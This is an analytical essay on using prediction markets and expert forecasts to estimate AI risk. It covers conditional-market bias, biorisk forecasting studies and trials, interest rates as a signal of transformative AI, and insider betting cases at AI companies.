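Bolton Bailey tried the two-coin game in a real market, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight's account that traders bid B far above A, although the prices were right by the close. Hanson accepts that prices in such games are badly biased, but thinks the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. An organisation can avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and allowing people with inside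 knowledge of the decision to trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisation can run a market before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

Dynomight and Hanson agree on more than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but would read them as sceptically as observational statistics, and Hanson thinks careful design can make them a good guide. The objection is serious for AI companies because they normally run tests in private, often after outsiders have made their forecasts, and decide on safeguards after seeing the results. Hanson's remedy would require a company to publish those results before trading, or to let the staff who know them trade.

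Random decisions are another remedy, which both sides accept in principle. If a coin toss decides whether the model gets the filter, traders can't infer anything about the tests from the decision, and fair prices in the example become 3.5% and 6.0%. Tossing a coin over every decision would be expensive, so Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise adopt. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random.

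The filter example suggests that they would. If the company dropped 5% of its planned filters at random, the price without a filter would rise only from 3.6% to 3.8%, because ordinary decisions would still outnumber random ones. If the market counted only the filters dropped at random, the price would be 8.4%. That is 3.4 points above the 5.0% risk with a filter, which is the correct measure of how much risk the filter removes in the cases where the company wants to use it.

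Randomising therefore works when someone controls the decision, will follow the result of a coin toss, and cancels all bets if the decision is made any other way. A company could do this when deciding whether to use a filter. A government is unlikely to do it with a law, and nobody can randomise whether the world's AI models acquire a capability. Markets also struggle with rare events. For example, Kalshi's one-cent price steps are too coarse to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

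### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

An organiser who asks people directly doesn't have to refund anyone and can use probabilities as small as necessary. The largest such study on AI and bioweapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The experts included faculty from top molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory biology.

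Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave the same estimate under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under assumptions about safeguards. One of the capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's answers included:

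| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers on the capabilities. In the last row, the safeguards are that AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By the median expert's figures, these safeguards together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or nearly 90%.

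Oddly, assuming that AI scored high on a test of virology knowledge raised the experts' risk estimate slightly more than assuming that half of non-experts actually made influenza virus. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have answered as traders in a conditional market would. The question assumed that AI would reach the test score by early 2026, although most participants didn't expect that until after 2030. If AI did reach it that early, it would presumably be ahead of schedule in many other ways too. The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% would then include the danger from everything else such an AI could do, and would overstate the effect of virology skill alone. Researchers could ask a panel, but not a market, to hold everything else fixed, although participants may find that hard to imagine.

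### Combining a public forecast with expert estimates

A market or a public panel can forecast whether a model will pass a published test, but not the risk that follows. An organiser can get the risk estimate from experts and combine the two numbers with the same formula that links a crux to a long-run forecast.

As an illustration, suppose a public forecast gives an 80% chance that models will have some dangerous biological capability by 2028. Suppose experts put the annual risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it. The combined risk is

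0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.2% + 0.06% = 1.26% a year.

All three inputs are illustrative. The 80% is invented, and the 0.3% is the study's baseline, which already allowed for some chance of the capability, so the figure without the capability should be a little lower. A forecaster could consistently hold both 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability only if they gave the capability at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%.

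The total depends more on the experts' estimate than on the public forecast. Lowering the public forecast from 80% to 70% reduces the total from 1.26% to 1.14%, while halving the experts' 1.5% estimate reduces it to 0.66%. The organiser also has to make sure both groups are forecasting the same capability by the same date.

This sum needs ordinary conditional probabilities, so Dynomight's objection doesn't apply to it. If the capability tends to arrive along with other dangers, the total should include them. The objection does apply when someone uses the figures to choose a policy. For the influenza capability, again with an assumed 80% chance, the total is 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.06% without the safeguards and 0.38% with them. The safeguards would prevent 0.68 percentage points of risk, or at least 680 expected deaths a year, but only if the experts' answers describe what the safeguards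 would cause.

### Experts who misjudged the timing

Participants expected the virology capability to arrive much later than it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

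That alone is not a good reason to dismiss the 1.5%, because a virologist may be poor at predicting AI progress but good at predicting what people would do with a capable AI. However, the conditional estimate also depends on a judgement about AI, namely how much a model that does well on a written test would help someone at a laboratory bench, which researchers have since tested.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing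 a harmless virus.

The trial had too few successes to exclude a sizeable effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group.

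The same kind of help made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5% to 28%. Experts had linked strong performance on that test to a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, but it evidently didn't translate easily into laboratory work, at least with mid-2025 models.

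In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The forecasters expected more uplift than the trial found.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
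| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate estimates. They were about 35 points too high for the AI group and about 23 points too high for the internet-only group, which did not use AI, so much of their error came from overestimating novices. This was one trial with small groups, but it does not support the idea that experts who misjudge AI progress can still be relied on to judge the biology.

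The two panels also erred in opposite directions. The first expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, and the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. These errors would partly cancel in an estimate of total risk, but only by luck, so the cancellation wouldn't justify more confidence in the estimate.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't follow their own conditional forecasts. By the time of the second survey, a model had passed the virology test, so anyone who accepted the first panel's reasoning should have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5%. The second group's median was 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. These were different samples, and some respondents may have been counting on safeguards, but the gap is a reason to treat the 1.5% as a loose opinion. The second group also disagreed widely, with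 the middle half of its answers running from 0.005% to 1%.

After 65 of the 77 forecasters returned and learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk under hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. Their median was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The 1.3% figure is close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza virus. The conditions differ, and both panels could be wrong, but the similarity suggests that an estimate of around 1% for such a world isn't peculiar to one group.

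A trial result is a better condition for a forecast than a test score. The trial assigns AI access at random, so it measures AI's causal effect on the laboratory step, and a market or panel can forecast the result and be scored within months. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Experts would still have to judge how laboratory success could lead to epidemics. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of breach reports, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of practically zero. It recommends adding bioweapons specialists, who can judge whether an attack scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners, who know which barriers are likely to hold.

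### AI forecasters on conditional questions

AI systems can answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply, but they seem weaker on these than on ordinary questions, where the best systems matched or beat leading human forecasters by late 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found a significant gap, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the concept of a conditional question. In November 2026, the specialists Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it had passed the average smart person. The institute is preparing a better measurement.

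Models also have trouble with counterintuitive effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked language models about the effects of policies and found 79.6% accuracy overall. Accuracy fell to 69.3% on cases where the effect could plausibly go either way, and to 38% on the effect of laws allowing people to carry guns. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in April. Safeguards can also have counterintuitive effects, so this weakness matters for AI risk.

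Organisations already publish or sell conditional forecasts made by AI. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both branches together to keep the two answers consistent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models estimated a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. On the condition that AI capabilities would reach the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast for the following March, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Nobody can check that factor against an outcome. Comparing it with human answers wouldn't settle much either, because human expert groups disagree with one another on these topics, as Jackson and colleagues note.

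The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. To get closer to a causal answer in the real world, Alexander describes having an AI forecast every combination of the relevant background factors and then varying only the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. At least one company does something similar, but no studies have measured how well it works, and the method can only adjust for factors that someone has thought to include.

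It also can't adjust for test results that the AI hasn't seen. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. An outside body or a government agency would run the forecasters, which would estimate the chance of a biological disaster if the company deploys a model, over periods from one month to a year. A high estimate would trigger regulation. In the filter example, such a forecaster would know which row of the table the company was in, so it would learn nothing new about the model from the decision to add a filter.

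## How does the time to settlement limit what a market price can say?

Anyone who buys a contract that settles in five years gives up five years of interest on the money. The lost interest is trivial for a bet on next week's model rankings, but for a contract on what AI will have done by the 2040s, it can be large enough to stop people from trading.

### The cost of locked-up money

Suppose two people trade a contract that pays $1 after T years. Each puts up a full stake, earns nothing on it, holds it until settlement and cares only about the expected return. Elsewhere they could earn interest at an annual rate r. The buyer of Yes pays π and believes the probability is q. The buyer of No pays 1 − π and believes it is s. Each will trade only if the expected payout is at least what the stake would have grown to in a bank:

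q ≥ π(1 + r)^T

1 − s ≥ (1 − π)(1 + r)^T

Adding the two conditions makes the price drop out:

q − s ≥ (1 + r)^T − 1

The right-hand side is the smallest disagreement that can support a trade. At 4% interest it grows quickly.

| Years to settlement | Smallest disagreement that supports a trade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percentage points |
| 5 | 22 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 18 | 103 |

The required gap between two traders' probabilities passes 100 points, the largest gap possible, shortly before year 18. At 18 years, even if one trader is certain of Yes and the other is certain of No, both should leave their money in the bank. Each expects to collect the whole dollar, so their expected payouts total $2, but the dollar they jointly put up would have grown to $2.03 with interest.

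Disagreements about AI are often too small to support trades on long contracts. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Even on a question where winners could collect, a gap of that size would support a trade only if the contract settled within about four and a half years.

Locked-up money also makes the price less informative when traders agree. If everyone believes the probability is p, nobody gains by trading at any price between p/(1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T. With five years to settlement (T = 5) and 4% annual interest (r = 0.04), that band is 18 cents wide. It runs from 41 to 59 cents if everyone thinks the event is 50% likely, and from 1.6 to 19 cents if everyone thinks it is 2% likely. In the second case, the contract could stay at 15 cents for months even though no remaining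 trader believes the probability is 15%.

### Selling early and earning interest

Traders can sell before settlement, so someone who expects news to move the price within a month gives up only a month's interest, about a third of a percentage point. This makes long contracts much more tradable than the derivation suggests, especially on questions where evidence arrives steadily, such as how long a task AI systems can complete unaided.

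But an early seller needs a buyer, who faces the same cost for the remaining years. A trader who plans to sell next month is also betting on what other people will pay then, which may have little to do with what will happen in 2035. If the relevant news won't arrive for a decade, it can't give the trader a chance to sell at a profit before then.

Interest on stakes goes further towards solving the problem. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as idle cash in late 2024, at about 4% a year. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a holding reward at a similar rate on selected long-dated markets. If an exchange pays a rate i on both stakes, and the interest compounds, the smallest disagreement that supports a trade falls to

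(1 + r)^T − (1 + i)^T

This is zero when the exchange pays the same interest rate as the bank. If the exchange pays 3% and the bank 4%, a trader needs to disagree with the price of a five-year contract by just under 6 points instead of 22. But an exchange can change its rate before the contract settles, so a trader can't count on ten years of interest as the holder of a ten-year bond can.

The bank may also be the wrong comparison. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years probably expects shares in AI companies to do very well, and will compare the contract with those shares. If both traders could earn 8% elsewhere and the exchange pays 4%, they must disagree by 25 points before a five-year contract is worthwhile for both, more than in the original case with no interest. The people with the strongest views about AI may therefore be the least willing to tie up money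 in a contract about it.

### Why small probabilities are hard to price

When a market pays no interest on stakes, a long wait for settlement discourages traders who would push a low price down much more than those who would push it up. Suppose a contract on a deadly AI accident within five years costs 5 cents, and a trader knows that no accident will happen. Buying No costs 95 cents and returns $1, a profit of 5.3% over five years, or about 1% a year. The trader would do better in a bank account paying 4%, and would need Yes to cost at least 18 cents to match that return by buying No. A buyer of Yes risks only 5 cents and loses very little interest.

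An exchange that pays full interest removes this imbalance, but not the fees. Under the standard formula that Kalshi used in 2025, the fee for C contracts at price π was

0.07 × C × π(1 − π)

dollars, rounded up to the next cent. At 5 cents, that comes to a third of a cent per contract on a large order, or about 7% of the most that a buyer of No can make. On a single contract, rounding raises the fee to a full cent, which is a fifth of the possible profit.

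The minimum price is another obstacle. Kalshi contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so the lowest possible price for a one-in-a-thousand risk is ten times its true probability. A trader who buys No at 99 cents makes about 1% if the event doesn't happen, which beats a bank paying 4% a year only in the last three months before settlement. Smaller price steps would let traders express a probability of 0.1%, but they would earn very little by correcting a price from 0.3% to 0.1%.

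Bettors also tend to pay too much for long shots. Economists have documented this habit since the 1940s, first at racetracks. Their explanations include that some people enjoy a small chance of a big win and that some misjudge small probabilities. A reader therefore can't tell whether a price of 3 cents on an AI disaster reflects a real risk of 3% or a negligible one that nobody finds worth betting against.

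### How accurate prices have been

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of public forecasts. It checked about a million settled questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years, and found the forecasts well calibrated overall. According to a news report on the study, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

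A quarter of a contract's life may be only a few days, so that result is weaker evidence about distant events than it sounds. The study also found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections. Prices can therefore be well calibrated overall but too high on the kind of question that AI forecasters ask.

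The economist Alex Tabarrok welcomed the main result, writing in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) that you "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, correctly replied that calibration alone is a weak test, and compared Brier scores instead. The markets beat the alternative forecasts on Brier score in most subjects, including an academic forecast of combat deaths. The exception was sports, where bookmakers' odds are themselves market prices.

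For the effect of horizon, the most detailed evidence is in Le (2026), *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. The first version, from February 2026, covered 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the current one covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts. Le grouped the trades by subject, size and time to closing, and fitted this equation to each group:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log(π / (1 − π))

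Here π is the price and P is how often the event happened. The intercept a measures whether prices are generally too high or too low. The slope b is 1 if prices are neither too close to 50 cents nor too far from it. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so long shots cost too much and favourites too little. The first two columns of figures below are Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last two use those slopes to convert prices into probabilities, assuming for simplicity that a is zero.

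| Subject | Slope 12–24 hours before closing | Slope more than a month before | Probability implied by 70 cents, more than a month before | Probability implied by 5 cents, more than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 81% | 0.6% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 | 81% | 0.6% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 76% | 1.8% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 73% | 2.8% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 76% | 1.7% |
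| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 69% | 5.6% |

A day before closing, prices outside politics are close to the true probabilities. More than a month before closing, most prices are too close to 50 cents. The error matters far more for rare events. A 70-cent price is off by 11 percentage points at most, while a 5-cent price could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0.6% to 5.6%, a ninefold range, depending on the subject.

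Locked-up money would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for long shots, and Le's study can't separate the two. Forgone interest can't explain the pattern in politics, where prices are too close to 50% even on the last day. One possible reason Le suggests is that committed partisans bet heavily on both sides and cancel each other out. On Kalshi, people made large political trades at less accurate prices than small ones, though the evidence for this on Polymarket is weak. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is statistical noise, so the table probably exaggerates the differences between subjects.

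None of the six subjects is AI. Le puts Polymarket contracts on technology launches in a large leftover category that the comparison excludes. A reader who wants to correct an AI price therefore has to guess whether it behaves more like a politics price or an entertainment price. Le also left out trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, where many prices on catastrophic risks would fall.

The longest horizon in the table is "more than a month", which groups contracts that have six weeks left with contracts that have three years left. Kalshi's data begin in July 2021 and Le's cut-off is the end of 2025, so the study can't include any forecast that took more than four and a half years to settle. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting advanced AI, and the public markets are too new to have produced many.

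Restricting a study to settled contracts also makes distant events look likelier than they are. A contract on whether something will happen before 2030 settles as soon as it happens, but can settle as No only when 2030 arrives. A data set that ends in 2025 would therefore include the contracts that had already settled as Yes and leave out all those still open. This bias could hide overpricing in the contracts that matter most for AI.

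### What people bet on

Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, audited Kalshi and Polymarket for the magazine Asterisk (2026). The audit covered markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus some older ones on Kalshi. Schwarz discarded subjects that seemed never to be useful and used AI tools to sort the rest, which left 6,797 markets that might help someone make a decision. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, competes with the exchanges by selling AI forecasts. Schwarz also decided what counted as useful, though the trading volumes are less open to dispute.

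About 90% of the money on Kalshi goes to sports, and more than 80% on Polymarket goes to sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Among the useful markets, 2,821 tracked risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading. A few dozen markets tracked AI, mostly which company would have the top model on a given date. They drew about $25 million, compared with $145 million for whether the US would ban TikTok.

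The AI markets also settle quickly and cover narrow questions. Schwarz's example is Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, which closes too soon to inform any decision. It relies on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which companies may be able to game. A government choosing a safety rule would learn very little from this market. The long horizons and low probabilities of AI risk discourage traders, and exchanges earn more from questions that people enjoy betting on every week.

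Schwarz then compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with what happened. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. The relationship was not statistically significant in shorter markets. One possible reason is that the busiest short markets are on entertaining topics that attract poorly informed traders, and experts take time to arrive. Another is that a few people may account for most of the money.

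That relationship needn't be causal, because people trade most on subjects that interest them, and those subjects may also be easier or harder to predict. Putting more money into long-dated AI markets might therefore not improve them. Decker tested the effect of added money by looking at what Polymarket traders do with their winnings, which they tend to bet on subjects they already follow. If someone who bets on elections and New York weather wins on an election, more money flows into New York weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather. Decker found that such windfalls did not change prices or accuracy in the short run.

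The two results are compatible because a sudden inflow of money brings no new facts, but people may build better models or do original research if they expect a market to stay large. Decker thinks this slower effect is probable. A sponsor who wanted better AI forecasts from a market would therefore have to commit money for years, and might do better to pay for the research directly.

Thin markets can also miss a danger. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as advocates of prediction markets had recommended. They attracted about $8,000 each. One was on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December. It was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it settled as Yes. Schwarz concludes that public markets can monitor risks already in the news but do not detect new ones. This is a serious limitation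 for AI, where a warning would be most useful before the risk gets enough news coverage to attract traders.

### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Some financial markets already trade on expectations decades ahead and attract plenty of money. Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as one of the inputs with real predictive value, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investment in data centres mainly shows that someone expects AI to be profitable, and a company may build them even if it thinks AI is dangerous. A better indicator is the long-term real interest rate (the rate minus inflation), which the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023.

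Their argument starts from a standard equation for how people divide spending between the present and the future. With a term for the risk of extinction, it is approximately

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. A person who saves a dollar gives up spending now in return for more later. The later money is worth less to them if they are impatient, may not be alive to spend it, or will be richer by then, so the interest rate has to compensate for all three.

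With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. It would be 31% if people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, and 13% if they expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 10% annual chance of extinction. Either way, people who believe that transformative AI is close should save less or borrow more, which pushes rates up. In early 2023, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid only about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

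The method avoids several problems with contracts. Bonds pay interest, so buyers aren't penalised for waiting. Nobody has to decide whether transformative AI has arrived. Nor does anyone have to collect on a bet after extinction, because a person who expects extinction can borrow and spend now, as Yudkowsky did in his bet with Caplan. Share prices are harder to interpret, since faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

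Unfortunately, interest rates are a blunt instrument for moderate probabilities. Suppose there is a probability p that, well before a bond matures, AI either makes everyone enormously rich or kills them. In both cases the bond's payout is worth almost nothing to its owner. The bond's price should then fall to 1 − p of its normal level, which raises the annual yield on a bond of T years by

−log(1 − p) / T

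For a 30-year bond, a 50% chance of transformative AI adds 2.3 percentage points to the yield, a 20% chance adds 0.7, and a 5% chance adds less than 0.2. Changes of these sizes also happen for many other reasons. By late 2025 the real yield on 30-year US bonds had risen to about 2.5%, a percentage point higher than in early 2023. By this formula, a 26% chance of transformative AI would account for the whole increase, but so could heavy government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group are not nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive soon, but almost no evidence about whether they see a 5% risk of catastrophe.

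The rate also can't distinguish a boom from a disaster, because δ and θg both raise it. A regulator would want opposite policies in the two cases.

Economists have reasons to doubt the equation. Growth and real interest rates have not reliably moved together over time, since demographics, government debt and demand for safe assets also affect rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish respond by comparing countries, and find that higher expected growth does go with higher long-term real rates. But none of those countries expected growth of 30% a year, so applying the result to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

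People may also react to AI in ways the equation leaves out. It treats the whole economy as one person who will share in the growth, but a worker who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more now, which pushes rates down. Money might also be worth more to people after transformative AI than before it if AI makes it possible to buy something far better than anything on sale today, such as many more years of healthy life.

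Finally, the argument holds only if investors have thought about AI and are right about it. If not, someone who expects rapid growth could profit by borrowing at today's low long-term rates, or by betting that bond prices will fall. That trade pays off only when other investors change their minds, and holding it costs money until then. An investor who is right about AI in 2040 might have to wait until the late 2030s for bond prices to fall.

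## What happens when people inside AI companies bet on what they know?

An employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday can buy the launch contract on Wednesday and collect by the weekend. Their purchases also push the price up, so anyone watching it learns about the launch early, but whoever sold them the contracts loses money.

### How an informed trader moves a price

In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how trading by insiders affects stock markets. The same logic applies to a hypothetical dealer who buys and sells contracts on whether a model will launch this month, when the launch is 50% likely. Of every 100 people who come to trade, 10 work for the company and know the answer. The other 90 are guessing, and half of them buy while the other half sell. So 55 of the 100 will buy if the launch is coming, and only 45 will if it isn't.

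The dealer can't tell the two groups apart, but a purchase is a little more likely when the launch is coming. After a purchase, the dealer should put the chance of a launch at 55 / (55 + 45), or 55%. Selling at 50 cents would lose money on average, so the dealer charges buyers 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, pays sellers only 45. On an exchange without a dealer, anyone who leaves an open offer for others to accept faces the same problem.

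Each purchase multiplies the odds of a launch by 55/45, and each sale divides them by the same factor. The price reaches 90 cents once purchases outnumber sales by 11. The table gives the figures for other shares of insiders.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Price to buy | Price to sell | Surplus of purchases needed to reach 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | Never reached |
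| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 11 |
| 25% | 62.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 5 |
| 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents | 2 |

With more insiders, the price approaches the truth faster, but everyone else pays more to trade. When 10 of 100 traders are insiders, the other 90 lose an average of 5 cents each, and that $4.50 goes to the insiders, who make 45 cents each. If half of the 90 leave, insiders make up 10 of the remaining 55 traders, and the average loss rises to 9 cents, which gives more people a reason to leave. In the worst case, trading stops and the price no longer reflects even what the insiders know.

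Insiders may also trade slowly. In a model that Albert Kyle published in the same year, a trader who alone knows the answer buys gradually, concealing the purchases among other orders, so the price fully reflects that knowledge only as trading ends. The public then learns the information not much earlier than it would have from the announcement.

### What is known and what is only suspected

OpenAI is the only AI company known to have fired someone for betting on inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* (February 2026) quotes a Wired report that the executive Fidji Simo told staff the employee had used confidential company information on outside prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the public cannot check the conclusion of its investigation.

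The same report covers a much larger set of suspicious bets. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, so anyone can follow an account without knowing who owns it. The data firm Unusual Whales examined trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, considering each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts), including bets on when products such as Sora and GPT-5 would be released and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

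The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the bets don't establish who was behind the wallets. One person could have opened all 13, or the bettors could have seen a leak without ever having worked at OpenAI. A proper test would also count the new wallets that made large bets on the wrong outcome.

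Other trades on the list are weaker evidence. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return and made over $16,000. Journalists were already reporting talks about bringing him back, so an outsider following the news could have made the same bet.

The four accounts that profited from the release of GPT-5.2 are also suspected, but not proven, to have used inside information. They had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, and it did so on the 11th. The Information suggested that the owners of such accounts might work at the companies concerned, but did not identify them.

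Only the Google case has led to criminal charges. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up confidential search data, then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44%.

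The bets were on which people would rank highest in Google's annual list of popular searches. The complaint alleges that Spagnuolo first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar for the top place, then switched to the singer D4vd when the internal figures changed (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). So the alleged insider wasn't certain of the answer in October either, but had a better forecast than anyone outside Google and could keep updating it.

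On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) notes that Spagnuolo does not flatly deny profiting from internal information. His main defence is that US commodities law doesn't cover the bets. The allegations remain unproved.

No known case of insider betting involves a safety test, a dangerous capability or an accident. The flagged and charged bets were on launches, Altman's job and search rankings. The OpenAI employee's trades could be an exception, since OpenAI has not disclosed what they were about. A simple explanation for the lack of safety cases is that public markets rarely cover safety, so there is little money to win on it.

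### The law in late 2026

US law has no separate offence of insider trading on prediction markets, so prosecutors rely on the Commodity Exchange Act and a CFTC anti-fraud rule similar to the one for shares. Under that rule, trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source can be fraud. An AI company's employees normally owe their employer such a duty. If the employer permitted the trade, there would probably be no breach, though the exchange's own rules could still forbid it.

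The law applies to event contracts mainly if they count as swaps, a class of derivative that includes contracts on events with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that a bet on search rankings is not a swap, and that treating it as one would make charity raffles and local ping-pong bets financial instruments too. States that want to regulate prediction markets as gambling make much the same argument.

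Courts disagree about whether event contracts are swaps. In November, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the exchange Novig, and held that its sports contracts are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). One trial judge's ruling does not bind another. The next test is the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of using classified information to win $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 7 December (Cohen, 2026, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*). Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic", but the court has left that question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

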